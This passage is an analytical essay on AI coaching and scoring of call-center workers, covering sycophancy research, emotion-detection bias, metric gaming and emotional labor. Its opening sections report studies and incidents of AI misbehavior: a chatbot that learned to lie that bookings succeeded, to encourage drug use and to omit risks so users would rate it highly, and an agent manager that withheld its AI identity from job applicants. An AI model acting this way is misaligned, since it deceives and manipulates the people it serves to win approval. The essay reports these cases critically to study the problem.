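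In one setting, users asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool failed. They disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it for themselves, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users wanted support for harmful plans or habits, such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to give it. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded this support, the chatbot learned to recognize them from hints in their background and gave everyone else proper advice.

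The problem was hard to fix. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. Using another model to discard harmful conversations worked better in some settings. It stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of booking. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often found nothing wrong with the retrained models.

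The experiment closest to coaching involved simulated users who were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to raise its ratings by leaving out the risks, so that more users would go ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic, and they tested no real users. The simulated conversations were also too short to show whether months of prompts would change anyone's standards. Still, the experiment shows that a system can learn to influence the people who rate it without being instructed to.

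Later research has mostly studied a milder form of the problem, sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on people's preferences increases sycophancy when it is more common among a model's highest-scoring answers than among its answers overall. For example, if 30 percent of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake but 60 percent of its highest-scoring answers do, agreement goes up because training moves the model toward high-scoring answers. In the paper's experiments, this difference predicted the direction in which models' behavior changed.

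Preference data often do favor answers that agree with the user. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of preference data from Anthropic, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. It also describes a study in which eleven models, in 48 percent of cases, affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took. Ratings may not be the only cause of sycophancy. Some researchers have found it in models before any preference training, though another test didn't find it in OpenAI's models at that stage.

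Commercial products have had the problem too. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve users' well-being, notes that OpenAI had to withdraw updates that flattered users too much. It attributes the flattery to training models to win short-term approval, which can conflict with users' long-term good.

### Ratings in both directions

When companies train a chatbot on human feedback, people rate its answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the chatbot to score well with that second model. A worker in conversation coaching is in the chatbot's position, because a model trained on many people's conversations scores her and she adjusts. She says the phrases that raise her score to everyone once she learns which ones they are, just as a chatbot becomes agreeable when people rate agreement highly.

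An employer could use the check from the research on sycophancy before turning on any prompts. If scripted calls make up 30 percent of all calls but 60 percent of the highest-scoring ones, coaching workers toward high scores will probably lead to more scripted calls.

AI agents can also chase a score that a person sets for them. *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, set up to run small businesses. A customer calling himself Mark asked one of them to include a trust score and a business score in every message. The agent offered credits in what amounted to a loan on terrible terms, and seemed far more focused on the two scores than on profit. One anecdote proves little, but employees can behave the same way, working to improve a dashboard figure while the business loses money.

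Training a model and coaching a worker differ in ways that mostly favor the worker. A developer can adjust a model's internal settings directly, but an AI coach can only talk to a worker, who knows it is there and has her own reasons for doing the job well. She can also raise her score without accepting the standard behind it. Amazon's warehouse workers learned to meet the metrics their scanners recorded while constantly complaining that those metrics were unfair. Their behavior changed much more than their opinions did, which may be enough for an employer's purposes.

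On the other hand, a company can withdraw a bad model and go back to the previous version, as OpenAI did, but it can't restore a person to an earlier state. Hochschild's flight attendant, for example, couldn't come down from her cheerfulness.

### Rules, results and goals

One objection is that many coaching products change people's behavior the way a smoke alarm does, without learning which signals get the most compliance. NICE's live panel and the European company's call classifier, for example, both work with settings or categories that people chose in advance.

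The objection is right about software that applies fixed rules. Such a product can narrow how people talk, and workers may come to prefer the script after hearing the same reminder many times. But the software isn't searching for ways to make them prefer it, though the people who write its rules may be. An employer might try several reminders, keep the one that raises sales and never ask why it worked. That process has the same structure as Krueger and colleagues' selection step, but it is slower and run by a manager, whom a worker can at least ask for reasons.

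The argument applies more directly to a coach that learns from results. The system must receive feedback on something that depends on workers, it must be able to vary what it tells them, and the feedback must cover enough time for changes in the workers to improve the results. A coach that chooses prompts by their effect on the current call meets the first two conditions, so it may learn quick tricks, but it isn't directly rewarded for changing workers over months. It would be if the vendor extended the period to a year or copied the versions with the best annual results.

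None of the coaching studies discussed earlier tested a system that learned from how workers changed over months. The chat assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied came fairly close, since it had learned from the outcomes of past chats. But that training taught it to suggest successful replies, not to find out which suggestions would make a worker easier to direct later. For now, the argument about long-term change is a warning about what a vendor could build. An employer could ask the vendor what result the system maximizes, over what period, and whether new versions are chosen by how they perform on the same workers.

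An agent can also pursue a goal without learning from the results. If someone puts a capable language model in charge of a business and its staff, the model can infer that changing how the staff behave would help the business.

### Agents with staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs put an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge of opening a shop in San Francisco. Luna had a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access, and its goal was to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and hired people. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Luna advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to fifteen minutes.

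*Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in August that Luna had recommended firing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and at first responded to the lateness with warnings and extra training. It recommended dismissal after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs believes this is the first time an AI boss has fired a human, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), but acknowledges that it had to remind Luna to act.

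This is poor evidence of a ruthless optimizer. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thinks a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner, and by August the shop had not made a profit. Smaller incidents are more relevant. Luna sometimes told applicants that it was an AI only if they asked. According to The Next Web, it explained that mentioning this in a job listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants." Luna's goal depended on people taking the job, and it withheld a fact that might have put them off. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on the test one applies.

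Luna also supervised staff through the shop's security cameras. According to the website Claw Times, NBC News reported that Luna saw a worker using a phone and tightened the staff handbook's rules on phones. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists the surveillance as a privacy concern. Any shop manager might make such a rule, but here the agent watched the worker, wrote the rule and was responsible for the profit, so no human supervisor came between the profit goal and the worker's conduct.

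Andon Labs' agents also depend on their staff to correct them. At a café the company opened in Stockholm, an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. It then suggested using the high-speed oven, until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026) reports that the baristas displayed its stranger purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. These workers plainly hadn't adopted their manager's standards, and they could safely make fun of it. Andon Labs formally employs the staff of its San Francisco shop and guarantees their pay. Fortune (2026) quotes its promise, qualified with the words "For now," that nobody's livelihood there depends on an AI's judgment alone.

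People can also take jobs from agents through RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026. Semafor reported that the site had more than 11,000 job ads, including one offering $30 an hour to count pigeons in Washington, and described an agent that paid someone to bring beer to a convention when supplies ran low. Agents don't write all the ads. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined 303 postings and found that 32.7 percent came through programmatic channels, which software uses. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that other researchers need to repeat this measurement on more platforms and over a longer time. It also lists unsettled questions, such as how people can give informed consent to working for an agent and who is liable if the agent's instructions are illegal.

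An agent that hires someone for an hour to count pigeons has little chance to change that person's standards, but a longer arrangement gives it more. RentAHuman's profile at Y Combinator, the startup investor, mentions an AI-managed laundromat among the projects that help the company learn how agents hire and coordinate people. If the company records which instructions people followed and what happened next, it will have the data to train an agent on what works. It may use the data only to write clearer instructions, but an agent could also learn from it which workers never refuse.

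People who work under an AI manager may also have fewer chances to notice their standards changing. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of workers' experiences with workplace AI, found that people presumed the system's assignments were correct. They had fewer conversations with managers and colleagues, who used to answer questions and allow exceptions. One worker missed those connections "because there is so much less interaction." In the invented example, a colleague might have reminded the worker that she used to hate the script.

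A designer could try to protect workers by telling the agent to count their enjoyment as well as output. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) puts people and language models in the role of a manager who assigns each project to an AI or a human worker. The manager learns how accurate each would be and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with her other work. Sometimes the AI would be more accurate on a project she would enjoy, so the manager has to weigh accuracy against enjoyment. Her preferences are fixed in the experiment, but an agent that managed her for two years could increase both output and enjoyment by giving her work she likes, or by getting her to like the work it needs done.

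## Does a higher score mean better service?

The four cases differ on whom coaching serves, and part of that difference is about the factual question of whether a higher score means better service. If a worker who raises her empathy score from 6 to 8 also treats customers better, then she, her employer and her customers can want the same thing from most calls. Otherwise, the customers gain nothing and her employer is paying for a higher score without getting better service.

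A score can be a poor measure of service even before anyone games it. An employer can check for this by comparing scores with an independent sign of good service. To find out how much gaming distorts the score, the employer has to compare workers under pressure to raise their scores with workers who aren't.

### Feelings in the voice

Software that estimates emotion from sound learns from recordings with labels such as "angry" or "calm." *Unrequited Emotions* (2026), a survey of research in this field, found that four of six popular collections of recordings consist of acted emotion. The labels often come from listeners, not from the people speaking. A model trained on these collections learns what listeners call anger when an actor performs it, so it may miss annoyance in callers who are trying to hide it.

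Systems that identify emotions from speech are much less accurate with untrained speakers than with actors. In tests for *MAJIC* (2026), a leading method identified the emotions of professional actors about 85 percent of the time, but those of people with no acting training only 65 percent of the time. The accuracy of a second method, which transcribed the speech and analyzed the words, fell from 88 to 44 percent. The actors used a much wider range of pitch, which made their emotions easier to tell apart.

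*Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) tested how well models detect frustration in real calls to clinical voice agents, and the models did worse than they had on acted speech. Bad phone lines don't seem to be the main cause. Putting the acted recordings through a simulated telephone line made little difference, helping some models and hurting others. When the researchers compared acted and real speech of similar length, a gap of about eight points remained.

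A model that agrees with listeners can also be wrong about the speaker. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (2026) tested models trained on listeners' labels against what speakers said they felt, and the models' performance fell. The models could estimate how positive or negative speakers felt if the subject mattered to them, but mostly couldn't predict how calm or excited they were.

Models trained on speakers' own reports can partly predict how people say they feel. For *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, 934 people made short recordings on their phones and reported how they felt at the time, giving 12,285 observations. The models' predictions had a correlation of 0.37 with reported contentment, 0.35 with arousal and 0.24 with sadness, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The strongest signal came from the words people chose. A correlation of 0.37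 accounts for about 14 percent of the variation, which is useful for studying thousands of people but much too weak for judging one worker on one afternoon.

In *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students*, the links between voice and mood or stress appeared mostly in changes within each student over time, rather than in differences between students. If call-center workers are similar, an employer might be able to use software to detect that a worker sounds more strained than she did last month, but would have a much weaker basis for ranking her against a colleague whose voice is always flat.

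Human supervisors have the same difficulty. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared outsiders' readings of written texts with the emotions the writers reported. Both people and language models often got the writers' feelings wrong, but the models did better on almost every comparison. An employer that distrusts emotion software therefore has no reason to rely instead on a supervisor's guess about what a worker feels.

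### Accents and autistic speakers

Random errors do limited harm when the software scores every call. Suppose each score is typically 10 points too high or too low. Over 200 calls, most of these errors cancel, and the worker's average is off by only about 0.7 points (10/√200). But if the software also takes 3 points off every call because of her accent, that will still lower her average by 3 points after 2,000 calls. Scoring more calls makes the employer more confident in a ranking that is still wrong.

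Most of the evidence on accents comes from related tasks. *CO-VADA* (2025) cites research showing that speech recognition makes more mistakes with non-native and regional accents, including Scottish English, and with African American English. These mistakes can make an empathy score wrong. For example, suppose a gauge searches for the five-word phrase "I understand why you're upset." If the software gets each word right 95 percent of the time, it will catch the whole phrase 77 percent of the time. For a worker whose words it gets right 80 percent of the time, it will catch the phrase only 33 percent of the time. Real products may accept near matches, which would narrow the gap.

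Newer models can process speech without a transcript, but accents affect their answers too. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much these models' answers changed with the speaker's accent. In one test, with 24 speakers, the bias was greatest when the models gave advice and smallest when they reviewed job candidates. Models that were more biased on one collection of accents also tended to be more biased on another, with a rank correlation of 0.76. *VIBE* didn't test empathy scoring, but this consistency suggests that an employer could check a model for accent bias before buying it.

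The speech features that coaching software scores may themselves be a problem for autistic workers. *Classification of Autistic and Non-Autistic Children's Speech* (2026) summarizes evidence that autistic people's pitch can be unusually varied or flat, and that their pauses and loudness can also differ. Researchers have used such features to distinguish autistic from non-autistic speakers automatically. Coaching software that rewards a lively pitch and short pauses would therefore partly score workers on whether they are autistic. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) cites a warning that software for diagnosing people from their voices may classify autistic speech as "monotonous."

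Autistic people differ greatly from one another, and none of these studies tested a commercial empathy gauge on autistic workers. A vendor could run that test on recordings it already has, but it would need to know which workers are autistic, and those workers may reasonably not want their employer to find out.

### Empathy in words

An empathy score can measure what workers say, as NICE's does, without detecting what they feel. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) found that people who described themselves as empathetic did not communicate more empathetically than others, as judged by language models. A worker can care about a caller and express it badly, so an AI coach might teach her to express it better without knowing whether she cares.

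Language models are fairly good judges of such expression. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models rated 200 text conversations on 21 questions. In each conversation, one person shared a personal problem and another offered support. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

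The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.60 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also more reliable than the crowdworkers. The comparison with experts slightly favors the model because Kumar and colleagues used the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's rating. Still, a model from early 2025 was already about as good at this as a trained person, and later models are presumably no worse.

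The experts agreed much more on some ratings than on others. Their kappa was 0.76 on whether a reply explored the other person's experiences and feelings, usually by asking questions, but only 0.29 on whether it communicated an understanding of them. An employer that built a score from the most reliable ratings would reward workers for asking about the problem. Asking has some value, but a customer on the phone mostly wants the worker to understand the answer.

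Experts also aren't the people who needed the help. In *SENSE-7* (2025), people rated how empathetic their conversations with AI systems were. Their ratings depended partly on their own traits and unstated expectations, so the ratings were hard to predict from the conversation alone. One poor reply could spoil the whole conversation. A score that averages over replies would hide this. If a worker gets 9 out of 10 for nineteen replies and 1 for a twentieth telling a widow to calm down, her average is still 8.6.

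Recipients can also misjudge the service they get. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared three chatbots that coached people to exercise. Some participants rated the deliberately unempathetic one as the most empathetic, although the researchers thought it was obviously the least, and a language model gave it significantly lower ratings. People who couldn't tell the chatbots apart still benefited from more empathy. A customer's rating is therefore better evidence of how she felt about a call than of whether it helped her.

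Errors compound along this chain, so two fairly strong correlations can combine into a weak one. Suppose a gauge has a correlation of 0.6 with an expert's judgment of the worker, and the expert's judgment has a correlation of 0.4 with how the customer felt. If the gauge picks up nothing else that matters to the customer, its correlation with how the customer felt is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which means it explains about 6 percent of the variation in customers' feelings.

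Human judges, like software, can rate formulaic replies highly. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) compared replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support, written by people with a psychology background and by three language models. Independent readers gave the human replies an average empathy rating of 3.71 and the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20, although the models kept using the same templates. This is mild evidence in favor of scripts. A customer may like a sympathetic phrase that the worker has already said forty times that day, because the customer hears it only once.

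Many automatic judges of empathy are cruder than the models Kumar and colleagues tested. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) says existing judges rely on shallow signs of warmth or on limited data, and finds that their scores vary with the length of a reply. On a busy phone line, a worker who pads her answers to raise her score makes every caller in the queue wait longer.

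### Customers who exaggerate

Some products also score the customer's mood, and customers can fake their moods too. *When Emotion AI Meets Strategic Users* (Yu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model of a company that uses emotion-reading AI to decide who gets more help. Customers who know this may exaggerate their anger.

In an invented example, the company gives a $10 credit to anyone who sounds furious. A mildly annoyed customer could pretend to be furious, but she would need $6 to make up for the effort and embarrassment. If the software flags everyone who sounds furious and nobody who sounds calm, she gains $4 by pretending.

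Now suppose the software is less accurate. It flags 80 percent of the people who sound furious and 30 percent of those who sound calm. Pretending raises her expected credit from $3 to $8, a gain of $5 for $6 worth of trouble, so she doesn't bother. Yu and colleagues found that errors can help by discouraging customers from escalating. But in this example, the errors also leave one furious customer in five without a credit.

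They conclude that emotion AI is worth having when misdirected help costs the company more than the side effects of emotional outbursts, such as damage to its reputation. Monitoring employees with AI may also be more profitable than monitoring them with people, especially if the AI makes some errors. But a system that is profitable for the company may still be inaccurate about a particular worker. If a caller's mood counts toward the worker's score, the worker has a reason to give in quickly to a customer who shouts for a credit.

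### Writing for a machine

People may work differently when they know a machine will judge them. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for twenty pictures of everyday scenes. They told about half that a human would grade the captions, and the rest that ChatGPT would. Everyone knew that captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate. Each caption in the top 30 percent for its picture earned a $1 bonus.

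People with an AI judge wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters against 229, and spent less time on them, 85 seconds against 94. They also pasted text into 20 percent of their captions, twice as often as the others. At a given length, their captions were worse by 12.1 to 20.5 percent of a standard deviation, depending on how the researchers measured quality. This is a small effect, which would move a caption from the 50th percentile to roughly the 42nd to 45th.

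The human graders' preference for captions written for humans depends on adjusting for length. Without that adjustment, they slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, giving them 5.07 points out of 9 against 4.97. They gave about one extra point for every 100 characters, so the 22 extra characters in the captions written for ChatGPT account for about 0.22 points. Subtracting that leaves those captions about 0.12 points behind. ChatGPT, which rewarded length only half as much, preferred the captions written for humans even without the adjustment, by 6.32 to 6.05. When the researchers looked separately at captions with and without pasted text, the human graders saw no significant difference.

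The experiment gives stronger evidence that people changed how they worked than that their work got worse overall. Whether the change is harmful depends on the value of extra length. It may add detail to a caption, but on a call it also takes up the customer's time. Participants also said they would be happier with a high score from a human than from ChatGPT (4.41 against 4.09 on a five-point scale), which may be one reason they took more care. An employer would have to weigh that against the price. Grading all the captions cost $6,480 with humans and $11.67 with AI, plus a day of programming.

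In other settings, people change what they emphasize. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about applying for jobs or college places. People who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human. In one study, the average for an analytical approach was 6.00 out of 7 with an AI assessor and 5.59 with a human one. The average for an intuitive approach was 4.20 with an AI and 4.82 with a human.

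Another study included a group who described themselves without being assessed, and they averaged 5.42 for an analytical approach. People facing a human assessor averaged 5.60, and those facing an AI averaged 5.85. AI assessment therefore moved people's answers further from how they ordinarily described themselves. If an employer had accepted only people above 6, 27 percent of participants would have got the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment.

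Workers who think AI values only facts might hold back the warmth their employer wants when AI scores their empathy. The effect came from people's beliefs about what AI values, and those beliefs were easy to change. In one study, Goergen and colleagues asked participants to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition. These participants then presented themselves as less analytical than people facing a human assessor.

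Workers with an AI coach are told that it rewards empathy, so the same reasoning predicts that they will display more of it. If a company scores calls without explaining how, its workers might sound colder. In both cases the score partly reflects what workers believe about the software. The evidence comes mostly from one-off applications in which people described themselves, whereas a worker who takes calls all year will learn from her scores what the software rewards. Human involvement may help, since the shift was smaller when participants were told that a human would make the final decision.

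### A dashboard that was optional

*AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a recent experiment that Hisham Abdulhalim and colleagues ran to test AI scores on real support calls at a US software company. They built a model that predicts a customer's satisfaction rating from the transcript and features such as interruptions and call length. Some workers got only the usual coaching. Others could also look at a dashboard with daily feedback on their predicted ratings, and some of these workers saw their team's average too.

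Offering the dashboard had limited effects overall. Workers who chose to look at it improved, but those who also saw how they compared with their team improved less. The account gives no figures for these effects.

A small overall effect can include real gains for a few people. If 20 of every 100 workers look at the dashboard and gain 5 points each, while the rest gain nothing, the average gain is only 1 point. But the people who look may be the ones who were already trying to improve. If they would have gained the same 5 points anyway, the dashboard had no effect. The researchers chose which workers were offered the dashboard, but the workers decided whether to open it, so comparing those who looked with those who didn't gives much weaker evidence than comparing those who were offered it with those who weren't.

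A bigger problem is that the researchers measured performance by the model's predicted ratings, the same kind of number the workers saw on the dashboard. A worker who learned that interrupting less raised her predicted rating could improve on this measure even if her customers were no happier. This makes the small overall effect more striking, because the dashboard barely changed even the number workers could see. Three of the authors were current or former employees of the company, which also reviewed and authorized the use of its material.

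The European financial company's results are easier to interpret in this respect because Fouarge and colleagues measured handling time, which did not depend on how the AI rated the call.

### What disappears when the target drops

Almog and colleagues cite a field experiment by Nagin, Rebitzer, Sanders and Taylor (2002), which found that call-center workers may respond strategically to monitoring, as a model of "rational cheaters" would predict. In that model, workers break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. It is hard to tell from the outside how much of a measured improvement comes from this kind of calculation.

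*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies a company in China that accidentally came close to testing whether a higher score means better service. The company, a large maker of medical devices, built an AI assistant for its staff in March 2025. Hardly anyone used it, so the company ordered about 5,000 employees to send it at least 200 queries a month. Those who repeatedly fell short would pay a fine of 200 yuan, about 2 percent of average monthly pay.

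The order got more employees to try the assistant. The share who had ever used it rose from 14.8 percent at the end of March to 59.1 percent by the end of June. But among people who used it in a given month, 12 percent sent exactly 200 queries and 95 percent sent no more than 220. Queries increased in the last days of the month. Gong and colleagues had the text of every query and found that 31 percent were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

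In July, after staff complained that the target took too much time, headquarters cut it to 100. Nineteen branches switched at once and others later, while fifteen kept the old target until the end of the year because the change came in a memo that some branches didn't treat as binding. So the researchers could compare employees under the two targets in the same months.

The lower target cut usage by about 29 queries per employee per month, and 26 of those were repeated or off-task. Useful queries fell by fewer than 3, which Gong and colleagues couldn't distinguish from no change. Sales staff, the only employees whose individual output the researchers could observe, sold 7 percent more. That estimate covers more than 500 people in eight branches, and its margin of error puts the increase between roughly 1 and 13 percent. The researchers can't say how much of the gain came from the time people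 saved and how much from better use of the assistant.

The method would also work well for empathy scores, although a query quota is a cruder measure and junk queries are easier to recognize than insincere sympathy. An employer could lower the empathy target for some teams, chosen at random, and see what workers stop doing. If they drop the third "I completely understand" and customers' problems get solved just as often, the higher target was producing padding. If they stop asking customers what went wrong, it was encouraging something useful. The experiment would also test whether phrases and real help compete for a worker's attention, which is an assumption of the economists' multitask model.

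### Closing the gaps

Employers could also respond to gaming by changing the software. For *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 managers, in 37 interviews, who had worked for ten food and grocery delivery platforms. Earlier research had mostly asked couriers, who described tricks such as faking their GPS location. The managers described how platforms notice such tricks, interpret them and respond, often by experimenting with the system. Dasgupta and colleagues call the workers "unwitting contributors to their own control" because the platforms later close the gaps that workers find.

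Workers who successfully trick an app or a metric can still serve the company's goals. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management* summarizes research by Cameron (2024) on ride-hailing drivers. Some drivers followed the app's nudges, while others gave it false data. Both groups felt skilled and in charge, and this aligned them more closely with the platform's goals. Amazon's warehouse workers, who used tricks to keep their rates high, were in a similar position.

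Closing a loophole can make a score more accurate. If call-center workers raise their scores by repeating one sympathetic phrase, the vendor can stop counting repeats. But then a worker who repeats herself because her caller is frightened or hard of hearing also loses credit, though she may not have known that repetition raised her score. Each new rule also leaves workers slightly less room to handle an unusual call in their own way.

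The interviews don't show that this always happens. Dasgupta and colleagues found that platforms react differently to different practices. Delivery couriers are usually contractors without the grievance procedures that many employees have. A call center worker can at least tell a trainer why she uses a workaround. The trainer may then learn that the score is wrong, which is more useful to the company than another patch.

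### What an adequate test would measure

To know whether its score tracks good service, an employer has to measure service some other way. The plainest measure is whether the customer's problem got solved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the number of problems resolved per hour, which a worker can't raise just by sounding kind. But workers who close their own cases can close them before the problem is solved, so a reviewer who doesn't know their scores should check a sample for correct answers.

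Counting repeat contacts is a useful check, because a customer whose refund never arrived will often call again. The count should include every channel, since she may email instead, and should cover enough time for a promised refund to become overdue. A low count can still be misleading, because some customers give up and a worker can discourage others from calling again.

Customers' own judgments would catch some of that, provided they are independent of the system. The employer needs ratings from actual customers, chosen at random and not by the worker, instead of a model's guesses. But Fay and Kozehgaran (2025) warn in *Learning from Service Experience Ratings* that companies that rely too heavily on surveys can overlook the quality that matters most to customers in the long run. Someone who calls about a pension can tell at once whether the worker was pleasant, but may not know for years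 whether the advice was right. For ordinary complaints, it would help to survey customers again a month later and ask whether the problem stayed fixed.

The employer can use these measures to check whether workers with higher scores get better results. Calls have to be assigned at random, or the score may look accurate when it only measures who got the easy calls. The employer should also check whether workers who solve the same number of problems get the same score regardless of accent.

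A score that passes could still stop reflecting good service once workers try to raise it, so the employer also has to test the coaching. It would randomly assign some workers or teams to coaching, leave others as they are, and compare solved problems, repeat contacts and customers' judgments across everyone in each group, including people who never open the dashboard. The trial should include any reward attached to the score, since a bonus can undo the gains seen in a pilot.

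An ordinary call center could run such a trial. If calls were independent of one another, an employer would need about 9,100 in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in repeat contacts from 38 percent, the rate at Alibaba, to 36 percent. The real number is higher because calls taken by the same worker resemble each other. But 147 workers taking 200 calls each, as at the European financial company, handle more than 29,000 calls a month.

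## What constant scoring does to workers' stress and discretion

A trial that counts solved problems and repeat calls can show whether coaching helps customers, but not how it affects workers. Critics often say that constant scoring takes away workers' autonomy. At work, autonomy means the discretion a worker can actually use over how she does her job, such as when to depart from a script or how long to stay with an upset caller. It is distinct from privacy, which concerns what other people find out about her, and from well-being, which concerns her health and how she feels.

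Scoring can affect a worker's privacy, discretion or stress without affecting the other two. If an employer records every call but never acts on the recordings, the worker loses privacy but can still handle calls as she sees fit. A worker who has to read from a script on unrecorded calls has little discretion, though she keeps her privacy and may be glad of the script in her first week. A worker with plenty of discretion can also be miserable, for example if she has to decide alone what to tell a suicidal caller.

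How much discretion a worker has depends on what she loses by ignoring the software's advice, and on whether she can get that loss reversed by explaining herself. For example, a company may tell her to rely on her own judgment and then cut her bonus when she does.

### Recorded all day

*AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) draws on a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers in British call centers. In telecoms and finance, 81.3 percent of agents worked under constant voice recording. The recording usually but not always comes with sentiment analysis, which rates how positive or negative a conversation is, so the share of agents whose calls are also rated by software is probably somewhat lower.

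Pannini and Benassi also interviewed union representatives at eight call centers, who said that sentiment-related metrics can change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40 percent. For someone who earns £2,000 a month, of which £400 is variable, that would be a change of up to £160 a month.

Some workers reported that their scores had dropped without explanation after the software arrived. Managers and developers usually told them the software analyzed only the technical content of a call. Many representatives doubted this and suspected that it also responded to tone or accent and could put neurodivergent employees at a disadvantage. Many managers didn't seem to understand the algorithms well either. This uncertainty makes it harder for workers to use discretion, because a worker who doesn't know why she lost money last month can't tell how much she would lose by handling the next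 call in her own way.

In some of the call centers, employees can ask a manager to review a call that scored badly, while in others a review is hard to get. Workers seemed less negative about the software where they could contest scores more easily and managers could correct them. A worker who loses £20 for staying silent while a caller cried can afford to stay silent on a similar call if her manager reliably restores the money.

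The survey shows how common recording is, but the claim that sentiment analysis causes considerable stress rests largely on the interviews. Union representatives hear more from members with a grievance than from contented ones. The 40 percent figure is the most they said pay could change, not the typical change. Call centers with a good appeals process may also have better managers or stronger unions, which could explain the milder attitudes there.

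Workers can't contest data they don't know about. In a 2024 survey described in CWU's *T&FS*, a Communication Workers Union page about its telecoms and financial services members, 87 percent of respondents didn't know what data their employer was collecting about them. Some 95 percent had never tried to find out how a particular technology worked.

Bot Mutiny's *Co-op AI Call Monitoring Scores Probate Staff* (2026) summarizes a Guardian report on Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that advises clients on wills and settling estates. An OpenAI model checks more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers pass and fail scores, partly to find ways for staff to sell more. Many callers have recently lost someone. One worker told the Guardian, "It's different from occasionally being listened to for compliance purposes." The Co-op replied that the AI is only a support tool and doesn't make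 decisions.

If that is right, the worker has lost privacy but not necessarily discretion, since managers may ignore most of what the software finds. With a long checklist, though, a manager can easily find fault with even a very good worker. Suppose she meets each of 50 criteria on 98 percent of her calls, and her lapses are unrelated to one another. She would meet all 50 on only 36 percent of calls (0.98⁵⁰), so a manager who wanted to criticize her could find a failure in almost two calls out of three.

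### The cost of pretending

Psychologists have studied the strain of emotional labor for decades, mostly in work that didn't involve AI. *On the costs and benefits of emotional labor* (2011) pooled 494 correlations from 95 studies. Surface acting, in which workers display feelings they don't have, was associated with poorer well-being, as was a mismatch between the emotions a job requires and those the worker feels. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.48. If faking and strain both follow a bell curve, 63 to 66 percent of workers who fake more than average are also more strained than average, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

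Faking and mismatched feelings were also associated with worse attitudes to the job (correlations of −0.24 to −0.40) and slightly worse performance (−0.05 to −0.20). Employers therefore have little to gain from faked warmth, even if they ignore its effect on workers.

Deep acting, in which workers try to feel what they display, had only weak links with strain. It correlated at 0.18 with how well workers performed the emotional side of the job and at 0.37 with customer satisfaction. *Emotional labor and employee outcomes* (Humphrey, 2023) pooled 175 studies and similarly concluded that emotional labor can harm or benefit workers depending on which kind of acting they use. *Why do emotional labor strategies differentially predict exhaustion?* (Huppertz, Hülsheger and colleagues) examines the idea that deep acting has opposing effects that roughly cancel. For example, the effort may tire a worker,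 while feeling sincere and getting on better with customers may restore her.

An empathy score can't distinguish the two kinds of acting, so it could push workers toward either. A worker who sees an alert has a few seconds to react, enough to say something sympathetic but perhaps not to feel sympathy. A trainer with an hour could teach her to imagine what the caller is going through, as Delta's instructors did. The choice between live prompts and later coaching may therefore affect exhaustion a good deal, but none of these studies tested it.

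Studies of surface acting, or faking emotions at work, don't isolate AI scoring as a cause of exhaustion. Most compare workers who fake more with workers who fake less, but an exhausted worker may fake more because she has no energy left for real sympathy. A run of abusive customers could also cause both. Even if surface acting caused all of the strain associated with it, the effect of scoring would depend on how much it increased surface acting. Assuming a middling correlation of 0.44, scoring that raised surface acting by a fifth of a standard deviation would raise strain by about 0.09 standard deviations, which is hardly noticeable, while a full standard deviation increase in surface acting would raise strain by 0.44 standard deviations, which is a serious problem.

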